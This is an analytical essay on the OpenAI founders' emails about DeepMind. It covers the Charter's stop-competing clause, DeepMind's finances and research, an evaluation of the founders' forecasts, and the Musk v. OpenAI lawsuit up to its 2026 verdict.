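This is weak evidence. Altman didn't work at DeepMind, Zilis doesn't identify the friend, and the two may have heard the story from the same person. Altman also helped run OpenAI, which competed with DeepMind for staff. Even if every detail were true, it would show only that some people distrusted Hassabis, not that he read their messages.

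### The promise to stop competing

On 2 April Altman sent Musk a draft of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the principles OpenAI would follow in pursuing AGI, and asked for his thoughts. Musk replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. OpenAI published the Charter the following week. In June, Brockman described it in VentureBeat's *OpenAI cofounder Greg Brockman on the transformative potential of artificial general intelligence* (2018) as "two years' worth of policy research".

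The published Charter differs from the draft in only a few words. In the draft, AGI meant highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable "creative work", and OpenAI dropped the word "creative". Both versions include, in a form meant for the public, Sutskever's private advice from January 2016 that OpenAI should become less open. OpenAI still published most of its research, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future.

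In the most unusual part of the Charter, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. It worries that laboratories might race one another late in the development of AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

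Armstrong and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2013, when they recommended encouraging teams to merge. Whether a trailing laboratory should step aside depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose Google is ahead near the end of the race, and that a success by OpenAI is worth 1, a success by Google is worth *v*, and a disaster is worth 0. If OpenAI keeps racing, it has a 40% chance of finishing first, but because of the haste the winner's AI has only a 60% chance of working. If OpenAI helps Google, Google's AI has a 90% chance of working.

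Racing is then worth 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.6*v*), and helping is worth 0.9*v*. Helping is better if *v* is above about 0.44, so OpenAI should step aside even if it considers Google's success only half as good as its own. But if Google's success would mean a dictatorship, *v* is close to zero and OpenAI should keep racing despite the danger. The most important term in the promise is therefore "value-aligned", which OpenAI didn't define.

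### Could DeepMind have qualified?

The founders' emails suggest that DeepMind would not have met the Charter's condition on values. Musk had written about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and seven months before the Charter, Brockman and Sutskever had said they shared his fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship. OpenAI also promises in the Charter not to enable uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". If the founders were right about Hassabis, helping him would have broken that promise.

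DeepMind had a better case on safety. Hassabis had objected to OpenAI's openness on safety grounds, and in June 2017 researchers from the two laboratories had jointly published a method for training programs from human judgements, as a contribution to AI safety. But in a letter of January 2018, Brockman mentioned the "fig leaf" of safety work that Musk had noticed "in other institutions". Brockman didn't name them, but they probably included DeepMind, since Musk was suspicious of only a few institutions.

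Nobody was close enough to AGI in 2018 for the Charter's promise to require anything of OpenAI. The previous summer, Sutskever had forecast that the necessary algorithm would arrive in 2023 at the earliest. To apply the promise, OpenAI would also have had to estimate a competitor's odds from outside, and a laboratory near AGI might well hide its progress. In January, Musk and Brockman had disagreed even about how well OpenAI itself was doing.

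Google's laboratories were the competitors most likely to build AGI first, so if the promise excluded DeepMind, it is hard to see whom it was for. Brockman may have been willing to include them. In January he had written to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", in the same passage as the "better red than dead" slogan.

Another part of the explanation is that the idea had a supporter outside the four correspondents. Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and later the head of its rival Anthropic, advocated a "merge and assist" clause, according to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by The New Yorker. He had not written the emails about Hassabis and may have thought better of DeepMind than Musk did.

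None of OpenAI's later descriptions of the promise names a laboratory, so they don't settle the question. In a draft announcement from March 2019, OpenAI said it was willing to "merge with a value-aligned organization", even if its investors then got nothing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". In an interview with Greylock, an investment firm, Brockman cited the Charter's concern about a race in the late stages of AGI development and called safety something "we can all cooperate on", even among competing companies. The website gentic.news gives Google as an example of a rival that OpenAI would have helped, but the example seems to be its own.

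In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Amodei put preserving the Charter's assistance clause at the top of a list of safety demands, and Altman agreed. In June Amodei found that the deal let Microsoft block any merger, according to a New Yorker passage quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed", Amodei recalled. This account comes from a man who left to run a competitor, and the Charter promises assistance, not a merger, so OpenAI could still have kept its word another way. But Microsoft competed with Google and would have had an obvious reason to veto a merger with DeepMind.

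In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the promise to step aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

### "Gotta get there first"

An undated note among the court documents differs sharply from the Charter on competition. The writer sums up OpenAI's situation as "race dynamics vs Demis + brain + whatever, gotta get there first". The writer later calls it better "for us to become increasingly kings of this industry" and concludes that "being the Kings of AI is not so bad".

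The undated note may be Brockman's, although PC Gamer attributes it to Altman and says only that it was filed on 6 January 2026. Brockman's journal entries were among the exhibits unsealed that month, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026), and the note's clipped sentences and self-encouragement ("Need to stop letting distractors get to me/us") resemble his private notes. He also wrote about a related subject on 6 November 2017, saying it would be "wrong to steal the nonprofit" from Musk. In the undated note, the writer tells someone who thinks they should have been happier to give "it" to Musk that "he's now given it to us".

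The authorship is uncertain. The words "you say" could also mean that Brockman was taking notes on a conversation and wrote down someone else's opinions, perhaps Altman's.

So is the date. PC Gamer guesses 2016 to 2018. If "it" is OpenAI, Musk had "now given it" to the others either when he broke off the talks in September 2017 or when he left in February 2018, and the second fits the words better. ("Brain" is surely Google Brain, although PC Gamer wonders whether it means neural chips.)

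PC Gamer also quotes the note as saying that DeepMind will "never do that much that's interesting", but PC Gamer added the words "DeepMind will" in brackets. The writer may have meant someone else, since this would be a strange thing to write about a rival one has to beat.

If a founder wrote the note in 2018, he wanted to win for reasons that had little to do with stopping a dictator. The author admits, "The grand upside is I want it." The Charter could still be sincere, since a person can want to win and still promise to stop if winning becomes too dangerous. But the promise is harder to rely on, because the people deciding whether a competitor was "value-aligned" would give up their own chance to win by saying yes.

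### A dark horse and a progress report

In November 2018 Musk told Gabe Newell, the head of Valve, that his involvement in OpenAI was "very limited". He still gave some money and heard from Altman every few weeks. He wrote that he had "lost confidence" that OpenAI could find the resources to be "an effective counterweight to Google/Deepmind" and had decided to try through Tesla instead. In April, Zilis had listed Newell as the only member so far of OpenAI's informal advisory board.

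Musk wrote that Tesla had cash flow "on the order of billions of dollars per year" to build hardware with "at least a dark horse chance to keep Google honest". Tesla's operations brought in about $2.1 billion in cash in 2018, but it spent about as much on factories and equipment, so it had little left for a race with Google. Keeping Google honest was also a much more modest hope than Musk had in 2015, when he liked OpenAI's odds of prevailing.

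On 17 December Altman sent Musk a progress report. OpenAI planned a last Dota tournament against professionals in early 2019, with no restrictions on the game. Altman said it was making "fast progress on language", and he hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot within a year. OpenAI was renting computers from Google, the company its founders had created it to stop, and Altman was working on a deal to move its computing "from Google to Microsoft".

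Altman also promised robot-hand demonstrations for early 2019: a Rubik's cube, pen tricks and the rotation of Chinese balls. Sutskever had expected at least one of the three by the end of 2017. Musk replied "Sounds good" to Altman five minutes later and offered to meet that Wednesday.

### "Not 1%"

On 26 December, nine days after the progress report, Musk emailed Sutskever and Brockman under the subject line "I feel I should reiterate". He put OpenAI's chance of "being relevant to DeepMind/Google" at 0% unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. "Not 1%", he added. He said several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". He also wrote that humanity's future was unfortunately in Hassabis's hands.

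He then linked to a New York Times article about the success of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and wrote that "they are doing a lot more than this". PC Gamer doesn't give the article's title, but the article was very probably "One Giant Step for a Chess-Playing Machine", an essay by the mathematician Steven Strogatz that the newspaper published that day.

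The email's recipients already knew about AlphaZero, although the article may have prompted Musk to write. DeepMind had announced the program a year earlier, and Brockman had cited it to Musk in January. Musk's conclusion wasn't new either. In January he had written of "certain failure" without "immediate and dramatic action", and if Brockman's testimony is right about the wording and the timing, Musk had already put OpenAI's chances at zero when he left.

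Musk's estimate of 0% applied only if nothing changed. He didn't estimate how likely OpenAI was to change, or what its chances would be if it did. If, for example, he gave it a one-in-five chance of finding the money and improving its execution, and a one-in-four chance of being relevant after that, his overall estimate would have been 5%, which is consistent with his email. "Relevant" is also a lower bar than winning, and he didn't say how anyone would recognise it.

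Musk's condition has two parts, execution and resources, but the rest of the email gives a figure only for resources. That figure is surprisingly high compared with Karpathy's guess in January that DeepMind might be spending $500 million a year, not counting computing. Two billion dollars a year, the smallest amount that fits Musk's words, would have given OpenAI four times that. Computing might account for much of the difference, and a laboratory that starts behind may have to outspend the leader, but Musk gave no calculation.

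Musk compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered "hopelessly behind SpaceX". He wrote that only ego kept Bezos from seeing it. He closed with "I really hope I'm wrong", so he may have intended the zero partly as a shock.

Altman asked to meet to discuss how to increase the percentage. He thought OpenAI had a good plan and a good path to the capital, but agreed that it wasn't executing quickly enough. "None of us want to be Bezos here!" he wrote. The path was probably the one he had been developing since March, when Zilis reported that four or five large companies were interested in investing with returns capped at 50 times their money. By August he had sent Musk a term sheet that advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

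Musk was not reassured. He answered that OpenAI was "not a serious counterweight to DeepMind/Google and will only get further behind", and was surprised that Altman couldn't see it. He added: "In general, always overestimate competitors. You are doing the opposite." He had given nearly the same rule alongside his odds for DeepMind in February 2016. The rule makes his estimate of zero better evidence of how he wanted Altman to behave than of the odds he would have bet on.

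The two men agreed to meet in Puerto Rico later that week. Ten weeks after the estimate of zero, Altman wrote to Musk that OpenAI was discussing "a multi-billion dollar investment" and asked for his advice.

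## DeepMind as it was, and what became of the forecasts

Karpathy and Musk guessed at DeepMind's budget, but they could have looked up part of it. DeepMind was still a private company under British law, and companies of its size have to publish accounts every year. It filed its 2016 accounts on 2 October 2017, four months before Karpathy wrote his letter.

| Year | Spending | Staff costs | Revenue |
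|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | £54 million | £44.2 million | Not given |
| 2016 | £164 million | £104.7 million | £40.3 million |
| 2017 | £333.8 million | £200 million | £54.4 million |
| 2018 | About £570 million | £398 million | £102.8 million |

The spending for 2015 comes from City A.M.'s *Google’s DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent*, and that year's staff costs from Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*. Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions* has the figures for the next two years. Those for 2018 are from Lanxon (2019), in *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*, except the spending, which is the year's revenue plus its loss and so only approximate. (Another Business Insider article calls the £164 million of 2016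 a loss. It was the spending, and the loss was about a quarter smaller.)

Karpathy put DeepMind's operating expenses for 2016 at around $250 million, not counting computing. DeepMind's accounts show £164 million, which was about $222 million at that year's average exchange rate, so he was 13% too high. But the accounts include some computing. According to Quartz, DeepMind had a "management service fee" of £41.1 million, which covered buildings and the running of its computer systems. Without the fee, the total falls to about $167 million and Karpathy's estimate is 50% too high. The right comparison is somewhere in between, since only part of the fee was for computing. He may have converted the published figure at an old rate, since £164 million comes to $250 million at roughly the 2015 exchange rate.

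His other guess, that DeepMind might be spending half a billion dollars a year by January 2018, was closer. It spent about $430 million in 2017 and between $700 million and $760 million in 2018, depending on the exchange rate used. Karpathy was also right that Alphabet could easily afford this, since DeepMind's loss in 2016 was less than 1% of Alphabet's profit.

The accounts also confirm that Musk's December 2018 demand for "billions per year immediately" was high. Even $2 billion would have been nearly three times what DeepMind spent that year, although the accounts don't show how much of Google's computing DeepMind paid for.

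### Staff, hospitals and chips

Hassabis said in 2017 that DeepMind had around 700 employees, about 13 times as many as the 55 OpenAI had that July. DeepMind's staff costs for the year, including pensions and travel, come to about $370,000 per employee, not far from the $300,000 that OpenAI had been offering a typical recruit. DeepMind's advantage was that it could pay such sums to many more people.

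Not all of DeepMind's staff were working on AGI. Its health division, which employed doctors, built software for British hospitals and studied how to detect eye disease from scans. Other teams reduced the cost of cooling Google's data centres and worked on Google Assistant. All of DeepMind's revenue in 2016 came from other parts of Alphabet.

The health work also led to the only adverse official finding involving DeepMind in these years. In 2017 Britain's data regulator found that a London hospital had broken the law when it shared patients' records with the company. This was stronger evidence for fears of a secretive laboratory gathering power than a dinner with Hassabis or a rumour about a coffee shop, but the founders don't mention it in their published emails.

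The founders were more interested in the chips. Sutskever estimated in July 2017 that DeepMind allowed each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work. Assuming that 300 of the 700 employees were researchers, that would be 15,000 GPUs, or 25 times OpenAI's whole cluster. The £41.1 million service fee gives a rough upper limit. At the running costs Sutskever quoted for OpenAI, it would have paid for about 50,000 GPUs for a year, but some of it went on buildings. So DeepMind could probably use far more than the 5,000 chips it had rented for AlphaGo, although it apparently had to share them with Google Brain.

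The founders had good reason to fear Google as a whole. PC Gamer reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, agreed in pre-trial testimony with a lawyer's description of Google as "by far the dominant player in machine learning" around 2015. Microsoft was a defendant with an interest in showing that OpenAI had needed its help, but OpenAI's founders had believed the same about Google at the time, when they had nothing to gain in court.

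### Who could overrule Hassabis

In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever had judged Musk's plan by asking whether it gave one man a path to sole control of AGI. Hassabis had no such path at DeepMind, because he was an employee of the company that owned the laboratory, and the laboratory could not cover its own costs. At the end of 2018 it had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including an £883 million loan from its owner, and it relied on a written assurance of support for at least another year, Lanxon reports. Alphabet later wrote off about $1.5 billion of debt, according to AIwire's *DeepMind, Google's AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020). Parent companies often finance research this way, so the debt isn't a sign of trouble, but Google could have closed DeepMind by refusing to give that assurance.

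Hassabis tried to loosen that hold. Sebastian Mallaby, his biographer, has reported that Hassabis negotiated with Google over spinning DeepMind out, and that the talks produced a term sheet (an outline of a deal, not yet a contract) in 2016. The spin-out never happened. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks, and that DeepMind's founders had considered a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use because they thought one company shouldn't control such powerful AI.

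If that is right, DeepMind's founders had much the same worry about Google as Altman did in May 2015, and a similar remedy. While Musk was writing about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", Hassabis was trying to free his laboratory from the control of a single owner. Nothing in the published emails suggests that the OpenAI founders knew about this.

The proposed spin-out could also suggest that Hassabis wanted sole control of AGI, since it would have taken him away from the only people who could overrule him. Whether it would have made him more or less accountable depends on who would have chosen the directors and whether they could have dismissed him, the same issues Musk and his partners argued about in 2017. Because Google kept control, the outcome is evidence of Google's caution, not of Hassabis's restraint. Still, someone planning a dictatorship would be unlikely to begin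 by proposing a nonprofit-style structure, and the founders never offered equally specific evidence that Hassabis was planning one.

Hassabis did win some concessions. He told an interviewer that when Google bought the company, "I insisted that we would stay in London", according to Business Insider. Google also promised never to use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, but has since weakened that promise, according to The Verge's *Does Google even want to win at AI?*, an interview from August 2026. The weakened promise supports the fear of Google much better than the fear of Hassabis. In 2018 Hassabis and Musk both signed a public letter against lethal autonomous weapons, probably the one Zilis mentioned to Musk that July in the email with the coffee-shop rumour.

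Hassabis's letter of January 2016 is still the best evidence of what he thought of OpenAI's founding. In it, he objected to giving AI away but not to having a competitor.

### After AlphaGo

Musk wrote in December 2018 that DeepMind was "doing a lot more" than AlphaZero, and he was right. In September 2016, DeepMind had introduced WaveNet, a network that generates speech one audio sample at a time, and Google Assistant was using it a year later. In October 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games and won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero followed that December.

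DeepMind produced two more results within a month of Musk's email. In early December 2018, its program AlphaFold came first in an international contest to predict the shapes of proteins. It made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 hardest proteins, compared with three for the runner-up. On 19 December, another program, AlphaStar, beat a professional player of the video game StarCraft II by five games to nil in matches that DeepMind kept private until January.

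The founders watched for achievements like AlphaStar, since OpenAI was working on a rival game. AlphaFold, which they don't mention in the published emails, mattered far more. Its successor predicted protein structures accurately enough to earn Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

These systems were also narrow. AlphaZero needed separate training for each of its three games, and AlphaFold worked only on proteins. DeepMind had made little progress on transfer learning, one of the unsolved problems on Sutskever's 2016 list.

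### The paper of 12 June 2017

Late on 12 June 2017, Sutskever sent Musk the update in which he called self-play "a key path to AGI". The same day, "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, appeared online. Eight researchers wrote it, nearly all of them at Google Brain and Google Research and none at DeepMind.

Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time and updated a running summary after each word. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, and learns which comparisons matter. In "the dog chased the ball until it burst", it can connect "it" directly with "ball". The comparisons don't depend on one another, so a chip can do many of them at once. This made it practical to train much larger networks on much more text. Sutskever's letter that night was also about the difficulty of dividing some work among machines.

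A year later, on 11 June 2018, OpenAI released the first GPT. Alec Radford, Sutskever and two colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it a little more for each of several tasks, such as answering questions. It beat the best previous results on nine of the twelve tests they tried. GPT was a start on unsupervised learning, transfer learning and language, which Sutskever had told Musk in February 2016 were all unsolved.

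Neither project needed much hardware. Google's researchers trained their largest transformer for three and a half days on 8 GPUs, and OpenAI trained GPT for a month on 8. The 600 GPUs OpenAI had in July 2017 could have done both runs, about 270 GPU-days in total, in eleven hours. Failed experiments would add to the total, perhaps a lot, and Google could run more of them. But these figures fit Sutskever's 2017 theory, that hardware decided which breakthroughs were possible, less well than his 2016 belief that powerful ideas from good people mattered most.

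His later theory fits what happened next. GPT-3, released in 2020, had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the first GPT and used the same basic design. OpenAI needed a supercomputer from Microsoft to train it.

Karpathy warned in January 2018 that Google could copy anything OpenAI published and run it at a larger scale. But OpenAI copied the transformer from Google. Google's researchers also built language models and chatbots, but Google was slower to release a chatbot to the public.

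### How little the founders wrote about language

Language comes up in the emails mostly in passing. In his June 2017 update, Sutskever mentions it only as something game-playing agents might invent among themselves. That spring, he and two colleagues had trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and found that it had learned to distinguish positive reviews from negative ones without being taught to. He left this work, a direct ancestor of GPT, out of his published updates.

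In April 2018, seven weeks before GPT, Zilis told Musk that the "sharp rise in Dota bot performance" was making some people at OpenAI worry that AGI would arrive sooner than they had thought, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. By December Altman was reporting fast progress on language, but he still put it third, after Dota and the robot hand.

One explanation is that the founders were writing to Musk, who liked demonstrations and could judge a robot hand for himself. DeepMind also missed the importance of language models for a while, so watching it closely didn't help. The founders' interest in games was still useful, because the trial-and-error training that OpenAI practised on Dota became part of how it taught chatbots to follow instructions and, from 2024, to reason through hard problems.

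### The forecasts, scored

| Forecast | Deadline | What happened | Came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2016: the chance of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" likely passes 10% | February 2018 to February 2019 | DeepMind had nothing close to AGI | No, as a 10% chance would suggest |
| Musk, 2018: 0% chance of OpenAI "being relevant" without "dramatic change" | None | OpenAI's resources changed dramatically | Void |
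| Sutskever: robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Robots still struggle with many household tasks | Not by December 2026 |
| Sutskever: AI solves a "long-standing unproven theorem" | July 2020 | AI has proved famous open conjectures | By 2026, about six years late |
| Sutskever: AIs "consistently" win programming competitions | July 2020 | OpenAI's models outscored every human team at a world final | September 2025 at the earliest |
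| Sutskever: "convincing chatbots", none passing the Turing test | July 2020 | GPT-3 was a borderline case, ChatGPT a clear one | Between June 2020 and November 2022 |
| Sutskever: hardware ten times faster every year | July 2021 to July 2022 | About eight times faster in five years | No |
| Sutskever: AGI for under $10 billion of hardware | None | Nobody has built an AI that is generally accepted as AGI | Open |
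| Karpathy: nothing but Tesla could reach "sustainable Google-scale capital" | January 2028 | Microsoft began investing in July 2019 | Wrong within 18 months |

Musk's 10% forecast is almost impossible to judge from one outcome. He gave what happened a 90% chance, and someone who had said 1% would have given it 99%, so the result favours the more sceptical forecaster by a factor of only 1.1. It would take dozens of similar forecasts to tell whether Musk's odds were any good.

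Sutskever's forecasts for July 2020 were much bolder, and only the one about chatbots came close to being on time. He also correctly predicted that none would pass the Turing test by then. In an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published in 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Programming and mathematics took two to three times as long as he expected. In the programming final of September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11.

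Whether Sutskever's forecast about a theorem came true depends on how its terms are defined. In 1996 a computer program had already proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1933. That program searched through possible steps by fixed rules and did not learn, so Sutskever presumably meant a different kind of program.

His worst forecast was about robotics. He had promised Musk that a physical robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube in September 2017. OpenAI's hand first did so in October 2019, and it solved the hardest scrambles only one time in five. OpenAI closed its robotics team soon afterwards. He also expected to "completely solve" adversarial examples by the end of August 2017, but they still fool neural networks.

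Sutskever's hardware forecast was far too high. He had expected speed to increase by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000, but Nvidia's leading chip of 2022 was only about eight times as fast as its 2017 equivalent at the arithmetic that neural networks use. The computing power behind the largest AI systems did grow several-fold every year, but mostly because companies bought more chips and ran them for longer. That made money even more important than he had expected. If chips had improved as he forecast, a laboratory could have kept up on a fairly steady budget.

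This also makes the $10 billion limit harder to defend. OpenAI's Cerebras order alone exceeds it. Sutskever could still be right if he meant only the machine on which AGI first runs. In August 2026, Hassabis was describing AGI as close (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*).

Brockman also made forecasts. He told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI was on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years, which nobody has done yet. He planned for 100 employees by the end of 2018, which was about right, and 900 by the end of 2020. OpenAI still had only about 770 in November 2023, a year after it released ChatGPT.

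Karpathy was right that OpenAI needed a rich partner, but he misjudged which companies could be one. Amazon, which he had ruled out, has since invested billions in Anthropic. Tesla's growth, which had seemed the least likely part of his plan, happened without OpenAI and without the fully self-driving car that he expected in two or three years. Its market value reached hundreds of billions of dollars in 2020 and a trillion in 2021. So Tesla could have raised the money, but OpenAI did not need to join it.

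### Why nobody can score the 0%

Musk's estimate of zero applied only "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". Three months later OpenAI set up its capped-profit company, which could take investors' money, and in July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, more than seven times what the nonprofit had ever raised. Microsoft added about $2 billion by 2021 and a reported $10 billion in 2023. Because OpenAI got the new resources, his estimate can't be called right or wrong.

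Musk's forecast came closest to being tested in the seven months between his email and Microsoft's investment. On 14 February 2019, fifty days after the email, OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of mostly coherent English. It attracted worldwide press coverage, partly because OpenAI at first refused to release the full version. OpenAI was arguably already relevant by then, though GPT-2 was not obviously a bigger achievement than AlphaFold, and OpenAI could hardly have trained GPT-3 without Microsoft's computers.

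Musk also claimed, without that qualification, that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". This was wrong, since Microsoft's investments before ChatGPT came to about $3 billion over more than three years, or under $1 billion a year, and the first money arrived seven months after he wrote. He was right that several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough for long, but he overestimated the amount needed by at least a factor of two.

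Altman agreed with Musk about the need for money. In October 2020, after Musk complained in public that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI, Altman texted him that there was "no way we can hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". Field lists the exchange among the exhibits. Musk had used the phrase "hold a candle" in his February 2018 email about Tesla.

In the same text, Altman called GPT-3 "the most powerful language model in existence", yet he believed that OpenAI was nowhere near DeepMind. He may have been flattering Musk's view, since he was defending a deal that Musk disliked. He may also still have thought, two years after GPT, that language was only one part of the contest and that DeepMind was ahead in the rest.

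### The rivalry after 2018

The founders continued to follow Hassabis's activities after Musk left. In March 2019, the day before OpenAI announced its new company, Altman texted Musk that he had "some mild Demis updates to share", and they arranged to speak by phone.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and for the first time Google was plainly trying to catch up. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put Hassabis in charge. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told The Verge that this was "harder than it sounds", like making one university out of Stanford and MIT. In 2017 OpenAI's founders had mainly feared Hassabis, although Brain had most of the chips. The merger gave him control of both laboratories, and Google made it largely out of fear of OpenAI, which they had founded to prevent one man from having that much power.

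The combined laboratory took the lead with Gemini 3 at the end of 2025 but had fallen behind again by the following summer. Its next flagship model was months late, and it had lost two prominent scientists to competitors. Noam Shazeer, one of the eight inventors of the transformer, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021.

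On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations and reports to Pichai, according to Nolan. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a founder of Google Brain, left the same day to start a company. Hassabis told staff that he wanted to concentrate on AGI strategy and on science, which had long interested him more than products. The change counts against Musk's claim that the future was in Hassabis's hands, whether or not it was Hassabis's own idea, because he gave up the daily running of the laboratory just as he was saying that AGI was near.

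The reorganisation led to another estimate of zero, from SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries. It wrote that Google's odds of "reaching the state of the art again have dropped to zero" and blamed the company's slow and timid culture. Hayden Field, interviewed by The Verge, thought this was far too pessimistic, given Google's money, data and products with billions of users. She expected Google to catch up repeatedly but not stay ahead.

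Google has since released Gemini 4, and at the end of 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic make the strongest publicly available models. Anthropic has had a large lead in selling AI to businesses, especially for programming. It rents computing power from Google, including TPUs. Sutskever had feared those chips in 2017 because he assumed that Google would keep them for itself. Google now earns a growing income from supplying them to a competitor, and the speakers in the August interview discussed whether it might prefer that business to winning.

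The founders hadn't foreseen a third strong laboratory, least of all one run by their former colleagues. In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Musk and Altman supported the call, and Hassabis then wrote that the details needed work but the "direction is correct", as Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports.

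## How the letters were argued over, 2024–2026

In his first complaint, in February 2024, Musk accused OpenAI of breaking its "Founding Agreement" by letting Microsoft have GPT-4, which he described as the first AGI. Fortune (2024) reported that he also demanded that OpenAI publish all of its research. Nobody had signed a document with that title, so Musk had to piece the agreement together from emails and founding papers. OpenAI called his allegations fictitious.

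From then on, the two sides quoted the same correspondence against each other. Neither denied that the founders had been afraid of DeepMind, but they disagreed about what the founders had promised because of that fear.

### What each side wanted to prove

Musk's case came to rest on the idea of a charitable trust. If someone gives money for a stated charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms, the recipient has to use it for that purpose. He argued roughly this:

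1. The founders set out in 2015 to stop a profit-seeking company, Google, from controlling AGI.
2. They promised to do it through a nonprofit that would share its technology.
3. Musk gave about $38 million because of that promise.
4. OpenAI then created a for-profit business that became, as he put it in court, "the main thing".

The purpose in the first step comes from the letters about Google. If OpenAI existed to keep AGI away from a large company's shareholders, a close partnership with Microsoft defeated that purpose almost as much as a victory for Google would have.

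OpenAI drew the opposite conclusion from the same fear. Its counterclaims of April 2025 describe the founders' dinner of July 2015 as a discussion of whether a new project could "become and stay competitive with DeepMind". On that account, the nonprofit was only a method of competing, and each of Musk's later warnings about Google's lead is evidence that he knew the method had to change. OpenAI cited those warnings alongside his demands for a majority stake, the chief executive's job and a merger with Tesla. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers said at the trial that the restructuring had been necessary for the expensive race against DeepMind.

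The founding documents partly support each side. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation commits it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit where applicable", and "where applicable" allows a large exception. Musk had also agreed in June 2015 to keep discussing with Altman which work to open-source. Both made his demand that OpenAI publish everything hard to defend. His claim about the nonprofit was stronger, because the founders chose to set up a charity and told donors and recruits that it was one.

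OpenAI's argument also has a gap. Musk's willingness to form a company in 2017 doesn't settle what the others had promised him in 2015, since people can agree to change a deal, and these talks failed. Altman then told Musk he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit. That is one of the clearest assurances in the published letters, but it came too late to explain Musk's donations, because he had given nearly all the money by May 2017.

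In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while Musk's lawsuit continued. She called the emails Musk relied on "highly suggestive" but considered it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed, and she noted evidence that Musk had thought of turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. In January 2026 she said a jury would have to decide whether Altman had promised Musk not to convert OpenAI, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reports.

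### The 0% email as evidence for both sides

In an email of 26 December 2018, Musk gave OpenAI no chance of "being relevant to DeepMind/Google without a dramatic change in execution and resources". He added that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

OpenAI quoted the second sentence in its first public answer to the lawsuit, and later used it as a heading. OpenAI argues that nobody donates billions of dollars a year to a laboratory, so anyone who says it needs that much is saying it needs investors. Ten weeks after Musk's email, OpenAI announced a company that could take investment. OpenAI says it sent Musk the announcement in advance, and that his only request was to make clear he had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". On this view, Musk sued OpenAI for taking the kind of funding he had said it needed.

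The first sentence of the email is more useful to Musk. Almost a year after leaving the board, he measured OpenAI by whether it could matter next to Google, which suggests that he still saw it as a counterweight and cared whether it succeeded. He asked for resources and better execution and didn't mention a for-profit company. His saying that OpenAI was hopelessly short of money doesn't by itself show that he agreed it should sell shares.

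I think most readers would say OpenAI has the better of this exchange, because Musk had spent the autumn of 2017 trying to create such a company and knew of no other source on that scale except Tesla. But an email from 2018 can't show that Musk consented to what he complained about in court, which was less that a for-profit arm existed than that it took over the charity. His lawyer Steven Molo argued that after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023 OpenAI abandoned its commitments to openness and safety and "enriched investors and insiders", according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

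### The verdict

The jury never reached any of this, because all nine members agreed that Musk had sued too late. They began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on 18 May 2026 and took less than two hours. The jury was advisory, so the judge could have decided otherwise, but she adopted its finding at once and said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it.

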